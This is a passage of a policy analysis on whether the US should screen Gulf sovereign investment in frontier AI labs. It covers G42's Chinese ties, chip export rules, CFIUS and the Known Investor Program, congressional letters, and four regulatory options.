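The UAE's interests diverge from America's on China. China is the UAE's largest trading partner, and the two countries' air forces trained together in Xinjiang in July 2024. One Emirati strategist told CSIS that a complete break with China was "anathema" to the country's policymakers. Whether the UAE can keep American AI out of that relationship is harder to judge. The longest test so far is Microsoft's investment in G42, which CFIUS did not govern because it was an American investment abroad.

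G42 had used Huawei equipment and owned shares in Chinese technology companies. After the *New York Times* reported on its Chinese links in November 2023, G42 announced that it would drop its Chinese hardware suppliers. "We cannot work with both sides," Xiao told the *Financial Times* (quoted in Fortune, 2023). In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. Microsoft (2024) described a binding agreement on security and responsible AI, developed in consultation with the US and UAE governments.

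The Biden administration defended Microsoft's deal with G42. Fortune (2024) reported that Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called it a "positive development" because it had pushed out Huawei. But in a letter published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024), two Republican committee chairmen, Michael McCaul and John Moolenaar, asked for an intelligence assessment of G42's Chinese ties before Microsoft transferred more sensitive technology. They wanted the assessment to cover research and engineering advances as well as hardware. Knowledge of those advances is also what matters most in a lab investment.

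G42 made real changes. Its representatives told CSIS that it had scrapped between $1.7 billion and $2 billion of Chinese hardware, though one admitted that much of it had already lost value. Microsoft officials said their staff had seen Huawei equipment being removed. G42's sale of its stakes in ByteDance and other Chinese companies is less convincing, because Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that the stakes had gone to Lunate, which Sheikh Tahnoon also oversees. If so, the sale did little to change the Emirati state's exposure to China.

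Most public information about compliance comes from the companies. The agreement covers cybersecurity, technology transfer and checks on customers, and Microsoft wrote in November 2025 that it had built a strong system of compliance and auditing. CSIS researchers toured a G42 data center and found no reason to dispute the companies' claim that its security matched American commercial standards, but they doubted those standards would be enough against a determined state. Commerce approved further chip exports to Microsoft's Emirati sites in September 2025, so officials were apparently satisfied, but an export license does not give the public the evidence that a published audit would.

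The next month, the *Financial Times* reported a more serious allegation, that American intelligence had learned in 2022 that G42 technology had reached Huawei and that China had used it to extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles* notes that, according to the original report, it was unclear whether G42 knew of the military use, and the UAE may not have broken any law. The alleged transfer predates Microsoft's agreement by about two years, so it cannot show that G42 broke its assurances, though it suggests why Washington wanted them. In *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), Jack Burnham, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, urged the administration to consider suspending all technology transfers to the UAE.

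The Trump administration has instead drawn the Gulf closer. In November 2026 the UAE and Qatar signed an American-led declaration on protecting AI supply chains. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) describes it as establishing a "common understanding" and proposing working groups. The declaration signals intent but gives Washington little to enforce.

None of this shows that technology has reached China through a shareholding in an American lab. G42 could pass on only what it had, and a shareholder that gets no information from the lab has very little to pass on. The Chinese connection is therefore a much stronger reason to worry about an investor's access to the lab than about its share of the profits.

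### Would computing power matter more than shares?

Most security writing about Gulf AI concerns chips and data centers rather than investment. Amodei also treated the two differently in 2025, when he sought money from the Middle East but still opposed large training clusters there. None of Mowshowitz's ten main takeaways from Anthropic's prospectus mentions foreign shareholders, and several concern who controls the company and how seriously it treats AI risk. Rostoum, unusually, argues that ownership itself is dangerous because AI companies now supply military capability. Her main example is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use, but she offers no evidence that foreign investors had any part in it.

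Computing power arguably matters more than a stake in a lab, because a state can use chips it owns to train and run models, while a 1% stake in Anthropic gives it shares it can sell. Under the 2025 agreement, the UAE was to buy up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with 100,000 going directly to G42 and the rest to projects that American companies manage, Middle East Eye reports. An unnamed American official quoted in Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* thought that the world's most powerful training site in 2029 might be Emirati.

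Washington at first withheld G42's share of the chips, then changed course. A rule that took effect on July 10, 2026 lets the UAE government and approved companies obtain advanced chips without a license. G42 is one of the approved companies, along with Amazon, Apple and xAI, according to Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that other buyers don't get the same access. MGX did not get the full exemption, but ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department promised to "favorably review" license applications involving it. MGX, which owns shares in all three labs, can therefore expect help obtaining chips.

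Supporters see easing chip exports to the Gulf as a way to outbuild China. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) argues that total computing capacity will decide the contest and that the United States needs Gulf sites to stay ahead, but it also recommends that the government publish the security conditions imposed on G42 and Humain. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy object in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) that it is unclear what the United States received in return. The Commerce Department cited Emirati help against Iran, trade, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, but these reasons make the easing look largely like a reward for past cooperation.

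Easing chip export rules weakens the case for screening ordinary shares, since it would be strange to screen a 1% shareholding closely while sending chips to its owner's sister company without a license. If anything, the easing strengthens the case for screening stakes that come with technical briefings. A state needs to know how to train a frontier model as well as have the chips, and that knowledge becomes the scarcer ingredient as chips become easier to get.

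### Is investment review the right tool?

Export controls have worked best in the Gulf. G42 removed its Huawei equipment because it wanted American chips, and CFIUS had no part in that. Export controls also apply to the technology regardless of who owns shares in the lab, and they can cover disclosure to a foreigner inside the United States. However, they cover only what the government has chosen to control, and they don't limit an investor's influence over a lab's decisions.

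Lab security matters more than investment review for preventing theft, because a spy doesn't need to be a shareholder. In 2014 and 2015, Saudi agents paid Twitter employees to look up information about the kingdom's critics, and a San Francisco jury convicted one of those employees in 2022. The scheme relied on staff accounts, so reviewing Twitter's shareholders would not have stopped it, but tighter limits on employee access might have.

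Contract terms are the least burdensome protection. A lab can sell shares without votes, briefings or a board seat, which may be enough for a small investment. But the lab can also waive those terms, and will be most tempted to do so when it is short of money. A mitigation agreement with CFIUS prevents this because the lab and the investor cannot drop it on their own. CFIUS can also look at an investor's stakes across several companies. MGX owns part of three competing labs, and none of them is well placed to know what MGX learns from the other two.

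Amodei's message to staff also supports the case for government action, although he was not arguing for it. If every lab would prefer to refuse Gulf money but none can do so alone without falling behind the others, a common rule would help them all. CFIUS is poorly suited to providing one because it reviews deals one at a time, has no authority over passive stakes, and cannot easily write a condition that addresses a lab's hope that the same fund will invest again next year.

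CFIUS would have even more trouble policing influence over the US government itself. The Commerce Department cited Emirati investment in the United States as one reason for loosening chip controls, and the Secretary of Commerce is a voting member of CFIUS.

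## Which investors to trust, and what wider screening would cost

The Trump administration wants CFIUS to sort investors by how far they distance themselves from China. *America First Investment Policy*, a memorandum President Trump issued on February 21, 2025, welcomes money from allies and partners, "some of whom have tremendous sovereign wealth funds". This is almost certainly an invitation to the Gulf states to invest.

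Trump ordered a "fast-track" process, based on objective standards, to help these investors buy into American companies that work on advanced technology. Limits on their access to sensitive businesses would ease "in proportion to their verifiable distance and independence" from China and other adversaries, including Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and the Maduro government in Venezuela. Investors on the fast track would have to avoid partnering with those adversaries.

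By contrast, Trump told CFIUS to restrict Chinese investors in technology, infrastructure, health care, farming, energy and raw materials. He also promised to seek authority over "greenfield" investments, in which a foreigner sets up a new American business instead of buying one, and to limit adversaries' access to American talent and operations in sensitive technologies, especially AI.

The administration promised to expand the "emerging and foundational" technologies that CFIUS can address, which could affect Gulf investors too. The expansion could settle the open question of whether frontier models are critical technologies.

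Two other passages in the memorandum weaken the case for reviewing the labs' investors. It welcomes passive investment "from all foreign persons", which on its face includes Chinese ones. It also says mitigation agreements should generally consist of steps a company can finish by a set date, rather than perpetual obligations. But a promise not to brief a shareholder on training methods is only useful if it lasts as long as the shareholding.

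### The Known Investor Program

The fast track has become the Known Investor Program, a planned Treasury scheme to vet frequent foreign investors in advance. In the second half of 2025, the Treasury ran a pilot in which some of the most frequent filers, from several countries, confidentially answered a long questionnaire. It then published its *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026), which set out 15 draft eligibility criteria and took comments until March 18. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* that the program should launch in 2027.

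An investor must have submitted at least three distinct transactions to CFIUS in the past three years and expect to submit another within 12 months. It must not have broken a mitigation agreement or misled the committee in the past five years. The other main criteria concern adversary countries. An investor is ineligible if:

- it or its parent has its headquarters there, or appears on one of six US sanctions, export-control or military-company lists;
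- an adversary government owns more than 10% of it or can appoint a director;
- a private company or citizen from an adversary country owns more than 25% of it;
- any of its directors or officers is a citizen of such a country or mainly lives there;
- it uses equipment from a company on any of three of those lists.

Membership does not guarantee approval. CFIUS would still study each deal, but it would already know the investor. The law firm HSF Kramer doubts that this will save much time, because many frequent filers already get clearance within 30 or 45 days and CFIUS must still assess the American company. That reasoning seems especially strong for a frontier lab, where the hard questions are about what the lab knows and who can see it.

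Gulf funds want the program anyway. Martin (2026), in *Gulf funds may be getting their wish for fast-track US deals*, reports that they complain that reviews take months and that CFIUS's reasoning is hard to decipher. Yasir Al Rumayyan, governor of Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, said the fund could invest much more in the United States without such restrictions. Emirati investors are also the kind of repeat investors the Treasury has in mind. They filed 18 notices in 2025, and the law firm Steptoe notes that the UAE, Japan and Canada were the three leading countries when CFIUS counted each transaction only once.

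### How far from China is far enough?

Gulf funds invest heavily in China as well as in America, so the distance criterion should be the hardest for them to meet, but as drafted it may not be. Most of the 15 criteria concern who owns and runs the investor, and Gulf governments own and run their own funds. None of the criteria limits what the investor itself may own in China.

The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects even very limited ties to adversary countries to disqualify investors. That is right about equipment, for which the draft sets no minimum amount. Read literally, the draft could exclude a fund for having one Huawei router in its office, but not for holding a billion-dollar stake in a Chinese AI company. G42 would have failed this test before it scrapped its Huawei hardware and might pass it now.

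The questionnaire asks about Chinese holdings, Chinese investment partners and plans for the next two years, and CFIUS could weigh the answers. But an investor chooses which affiliates to include in its application, so MGX could apply without Lunate, which reportedly took over G42's Chinese shares. MGX also has its own Chinese partner, ByteDance, which kept a minority stake in TikTok's American business when MGX bought into it in January 2026. Since Trump promoted that deal, it would be awkward for the Treasury to count it against MGX.

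Swift and Soh (2026) want the Treasury to go further in *Strengthening Transparency, Eligibility, and Jurisdictional Scope in Foreign Investment Reviews*, written for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. They would also exclude investors from third countries that help adversaries evade sanctions or obtain controlled technology. Their examples include Turkey, Singapore and South Africa. Applied evenly, this rule might well exclude the UAE, given the allegation that G42's technology reached Huawei, but it could also exclude Singapore's GIC and Temasek, which few people regard as a threat. Their stronger point is that a voluntary program vets only investors who volunteer, and an adversary is more likely to hide behind an American shell company.

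### What congressional Democrats have asked for

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, has signed four letters related to Gulf or Chinese money in American technology, but she did not use any of them to ask CFIUS to review a Gulf stake in an AI lab.

In 2025 she and Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, urged the administration to reconsider its chip deals with Saudi Arabia and the UAE. They called the deals "a breathtaking rollback of export control restrictions" that could send technology to China and Russia, according to The Media Line's *Senate Democrats Warn Against AI Chip Deals With Gulf States*. The Commerce and State Departments defended their approach, citing safeguards and US-approved data-center operators. Nvidia said the deals would benefit the American economy. The administration later loosened the chip rules further.

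On February 5, 2026, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about Chinese money in SpaceX, three days after the company's merger with xAI became public. The letter cites testimony that an investor close to SpaceX had routed Chinese money through the Caribbean to buy SpaceX shares (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). The senators asked for an immediate review of the company's foreign ownership, and for the Pentagon and Treasury to consider whether CFIUS had jurisdiction. They acknowledged that nobody outside SpaceX knew how much of the company Chinese investors owned, or whether those investors had any influence. The letter does not mention Humain, whose $3 billion stake in xAI was about to become SpaceX shares.

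The senators also asked how Chinese shareholdings in SpaceX could be consistent with the America First Investment Policy. If the shares carry no special rights, the administration can easily answer that they are consistent, because the policy is to welcome passive investment from everyone.

### Why the World Liberty stake matters

Warren's other two letters concern the reviewer as much as the investor. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, an investment vehicle backed by Sheikh Tahnoon reportedly agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Warren and Kim wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the deal on February 13, 2026 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). According to press reports cited in the letter, $187 million went to Trump family entities, and executives who also worked for G42 got two of the company's five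 board seats.

The senators asked whether the parties had filed with CFIUS, whether the committee had reviewed or fast-tracked the deal, and whether Bessent had discussed it with Trump. The White House usually responds to questions about the family's businesses by saying that Trump has no conflict of interest because his children manage his assets in a trust. That leaves open who profits from the businesses. Four months later, Warren and four other senior Democrats asked Republican committee chairmen to hold hearings, in another letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). They wanted officials to testify under oath about what they had known of the payments, which suggests that any answers the senators had received did not satisfy them.

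CFIUS could probably have reviewed the purchase if World Liberty's customer data counts as sensitive under the regulations, because board seats are enough to make it a covered investment. It is less clear whether the parties had to file. A 49% stake is well above the 25% threshold for a government investor, but that rule applies only if a foreign state owns enough of the buyer. The buyer was backed by the UAE's national security adviser and could be either an arm of the state or his private investment.

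The connection with the labs is direct because Sheikh Tahnoon chairs MGX, which used World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion investment in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. Members of Trump's cabinet sit on CFIUS and could clear an MGX purchase. If CFIUS recommended blocking it, Trump would make the decision. Warren and Kim also cite reporting that the UAE lobbied for the fast-track pilot. The Democrats list arms and chip sales that followed the World Liberty deal, but the order of events doesn't show that the money caused them, and the Biden administration had also supported closer technology ties with the UAE. Still, these financial ties mean that a clearance from this CFIUS would reassure fewer people.

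Trust in CFIUS had already suffered. Legis1 reports that Trump reopened the review of Nippon Steel's bid for U.S. Steel, which President Biden had blocked, and allowed the bid on terms that gave the government certain rights in the company. At a House hearing in January 2026, members disagreed about which president had politicized CFIUS, according to Debevoise's *Key Takeaways from House Subcommittee Hearing on CFIUS* (2026). Chris Pilkerton, the Treasury official who runs the CFIUS process, promised at the hearing to double its research team and recruit AI specialists. That would help CFIUS understand a lab, but it wouldn't make the final decision more independent.

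### Bills before Congress

Lawmakers have shown much more interest in farmland than in AI shareholdings. Representative Frank Lucas's Agricultural Risk Review Act would give the Secretary of Agriculture a place on CFIUS for farm-related deals. Lucas said at a July 2025 hearing that the bill had passed the House (House Financial Services Committee, *U.S. Policy on Investment Security*, 2025). Two witnesses with CFIUS experience told him that the department already took part in such reviews, so the bill would mostly make existing practice permanent.

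Members have also pressed to give CFIUS power over greenfield investment, mainly with China in mind. The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, which Congress passed in late 2025, governs American investment abroad. These measures concern China, farmland and who sits on the committee. None would extend CFIUS review to passive minority stakes in AI labs, or to Gulf capital as such. Other members may have introduced narrower bills, but the House subcommittee responsible for CFIUS has focused on these issues.

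### The venture industry's case

Venture investors have argued since 2018 that review hurts companies that can't wait for clearance. Scott Kupor, a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz who then chaired the National Venture Capital Association, told senators that clearance could take four months or more, including preparation (*Written Testimony of Scott Kupor*, 2018). Investors often decide on a funding round in weeks or days.

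Kupor gave the example of a start-up that sells 20% of itself for $50 million. A foreign company provides a quarter of the money and gets 5% of the start-up. If nobody is sure whether the foreign company must file, the other investors will probably leave it out rather than wait, and the start-up loses that $12.5 million investment. He asked Congress to exempt small stakes, define passive investment more broadly and exempt more friendly countries.

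Congress met part of this objection by exempting passive stakes and American funds with foreign investors, but the industry still wanted more certainty. Axios' *Venture capital industry wants more clarity on foreign investment rules* (2019) reported that the National Venture Capital Association had raised 11 problems with the new rules. The association again asked for a broader definition of passivity, and in March 2026 it filed comments on the Known Investor Program. Venture firms have an interest in these rules because they raise money from foreign investors, including some in the Middle East, but Kupor's point about timing is sound.

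It is harder to establish whether the 2018 law drove capital away. Jonathan Samford, who represents foreign companies with American operations, told the 2025 House hearing that Chinese investment had fallen by about 15% since the law, while investment from allies had grown. Brian Reissaus, a former senior CFIUS official, pointed out that withdrawn and refiled notices hit record levels between 2021 and 2023, even though Chinese investment had collapsed. He inferred that delays were increasingly affecting friendly investors.

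Neither comparison isolates the law's effect or measures venture funding. Chinese participation in American venture deals was already declining, from 305 deals in 2015 to 260 in 2017, according to data in Kupor's testimony, so a before-and-after comparison would attribute to the law a decline that began earlier. A better study would compare start-ups in controlled technologies with similar start-ups in uncontrolled ones. It would count the money they raised from all sources, since American money may have replaced foreign money. At the same hearing, Sarah Bauerle Danzman, a political scientist who had worked on CFIUS cases, said the size of the problem and the cost of the solutions were still very uncertain. She urged Congress to require regular cost-benefit studies.

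CFIUS's own figures suggest that most deals survive review. Simpson Thacher's *Key Takeaways from the CFIUS Annual Report to Congress* (2026) reports 347 filings in 2025, up from 325 in 2024 but well below the roughly 440 in 2022. CFIUS cleared 67% at the first stage and imposed conditions on about 12% of full notices. Steptoe counts seven deals, about 3% of notices, that the parties abandoned because they and CFIUS could not resolve a security risk. Clifford Chance (2026) says the number of deals that CFIUS effectively blocked rose in 2025.

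These percentages leave out the deals Kupor worried about most, in which a start-up turned down foreign money to avoid filing. They also cover every industry, from ports to software. CFIUS's legal deadlines are less firm than they look, since lapses in government funding paused them for more than 120 days in 2025.

### Does a start-up's problem apply to a $65 billion round?

Waiting for a review would usually cost a frontier lab little. If a Gulf fund agreed to put $2 billion into a lab and the review took four months, borrowing the same sum in the meantime at 5% annual interest would cost the lab about $33 million, or 0.05% of a round the size of Anthropic's Series H. The Treasury charges at most $300,000 to file a notice. The lab could also close the round with its other investors and take the Gulf fund's money after clearance, an option that a start-up with five months of cash left doesn't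 have.

Delay could still matter to a lab that is raising money quickly. Anthropic closed its Series G in February 2026 and its Series H in May, so a four-month review of an investment in the first round could have continued past the close of the second. Uncertainty would probably do more harm than delay. A fund that expects politics to influence the outcome of a review may demand a lower price or invest elsewhere, and a lab may hesitate to let such a fund lead a round.

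A rule limited to sovereign stakes in a few frontier labs would add only a small number of cases. Gulf investors made at least a dozen known purchases in the three labs between October 2024 and November 2026, or about six a year, which is less than 2% of CFIUS's 2025 caseload. Reissaus warned that wider jurisdiction would mostly catch harmless investment and leave CFIUS less time for each case. That is a good argument against a broad expansion but a weak one against this narrower rule.

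### Four options

The table shows how four possible rules would treat a Gulf fund that buys 1% of a lab and gets no special rights, and what would happen if the lab later offered to brief the fund on its training methods.

| Rule | The share purchase | The later briefings |
|---|---|---|
| Present rules | Outside CFIUS's authority | Reviewable only if the models are critical technologies |
| Mandatory notice for sovereign stakes | Fund files and waits | CFIUS can forbid them as a condition of clearance |
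| Ban on certain rights | Allowed without filing | Illegal |
| Public disclosure alone | Lab publishes the stake | Lab publishes the arrangement |

The strongest argument for keeping the present rules is that no public case shows a Gulf investor misusing a stake in a lab. Reissaus argued that Congress should expand review only on evidence of a defined risk, and by that standard the case for reviewing ordinary shares is weak. But whether the present rules cover knowledge of how to train a frontier model, the most useful thing a lab could give a rival state, depends on an unsettled question of export law.

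Mandatory notice would let CFIUS see every stake and impose conditions that the lab and fund could not quietly drop. Requiring notice for stakes below 10% would take a new statute. The rule would also work poorly for listed companies, since a sovereign fund might buy Anthropic shares on any trading day, and Norway's fund would have to file as well as Abu Dhabi's. A minimum of perhaps 1% would solve most of that. The World Liberty problem is harder to fix because CFIUS works in secret and its clearance normally protects a deal from later review. If political favor did influence a decision, mandatory notice could give an Emirati stake more protection from the next administration than it has now.

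A ban on certain rights would depend less on the reviewer. Congress could forbid labs from giving sovereign investors board or observer seats, model weights, or nonpublic details of training methods. The labs would lose little if the investments are as "purely financial" as Anthropic said it wanted. Congress would need to draft the ban carefully, because Humain is also building a data center with xAI and has to know something about the machines in it. Congress could also cap the size of a state's stake, counting all of its funds together. A 5% cap would have allowed a single state to hold about $48 billion of Anthropic in May 2026, so it would probably not restrict anyone yet. Neither a ban nor a cap would stop a state from influencing a lab that hopes for more of its money in the next round.

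Disclosure is the cheapest option and the only one that would let the public see whether a problem exists. Labs now name their Gulf investors but don't say how much each investor owns or what rights it has. If a rule required labs to publish both, Congress could see whether MGX got anything unusual for co-leading a round, and no one would have to trust CFIUS's judgment. Some funds that value privacy might invest less, and publication alone would not stop a lab from giving an investor too much access. But disclosure combined with a narrow ban on technical and board access would deal with the most serious risk at less cost than reviewing every purchase.
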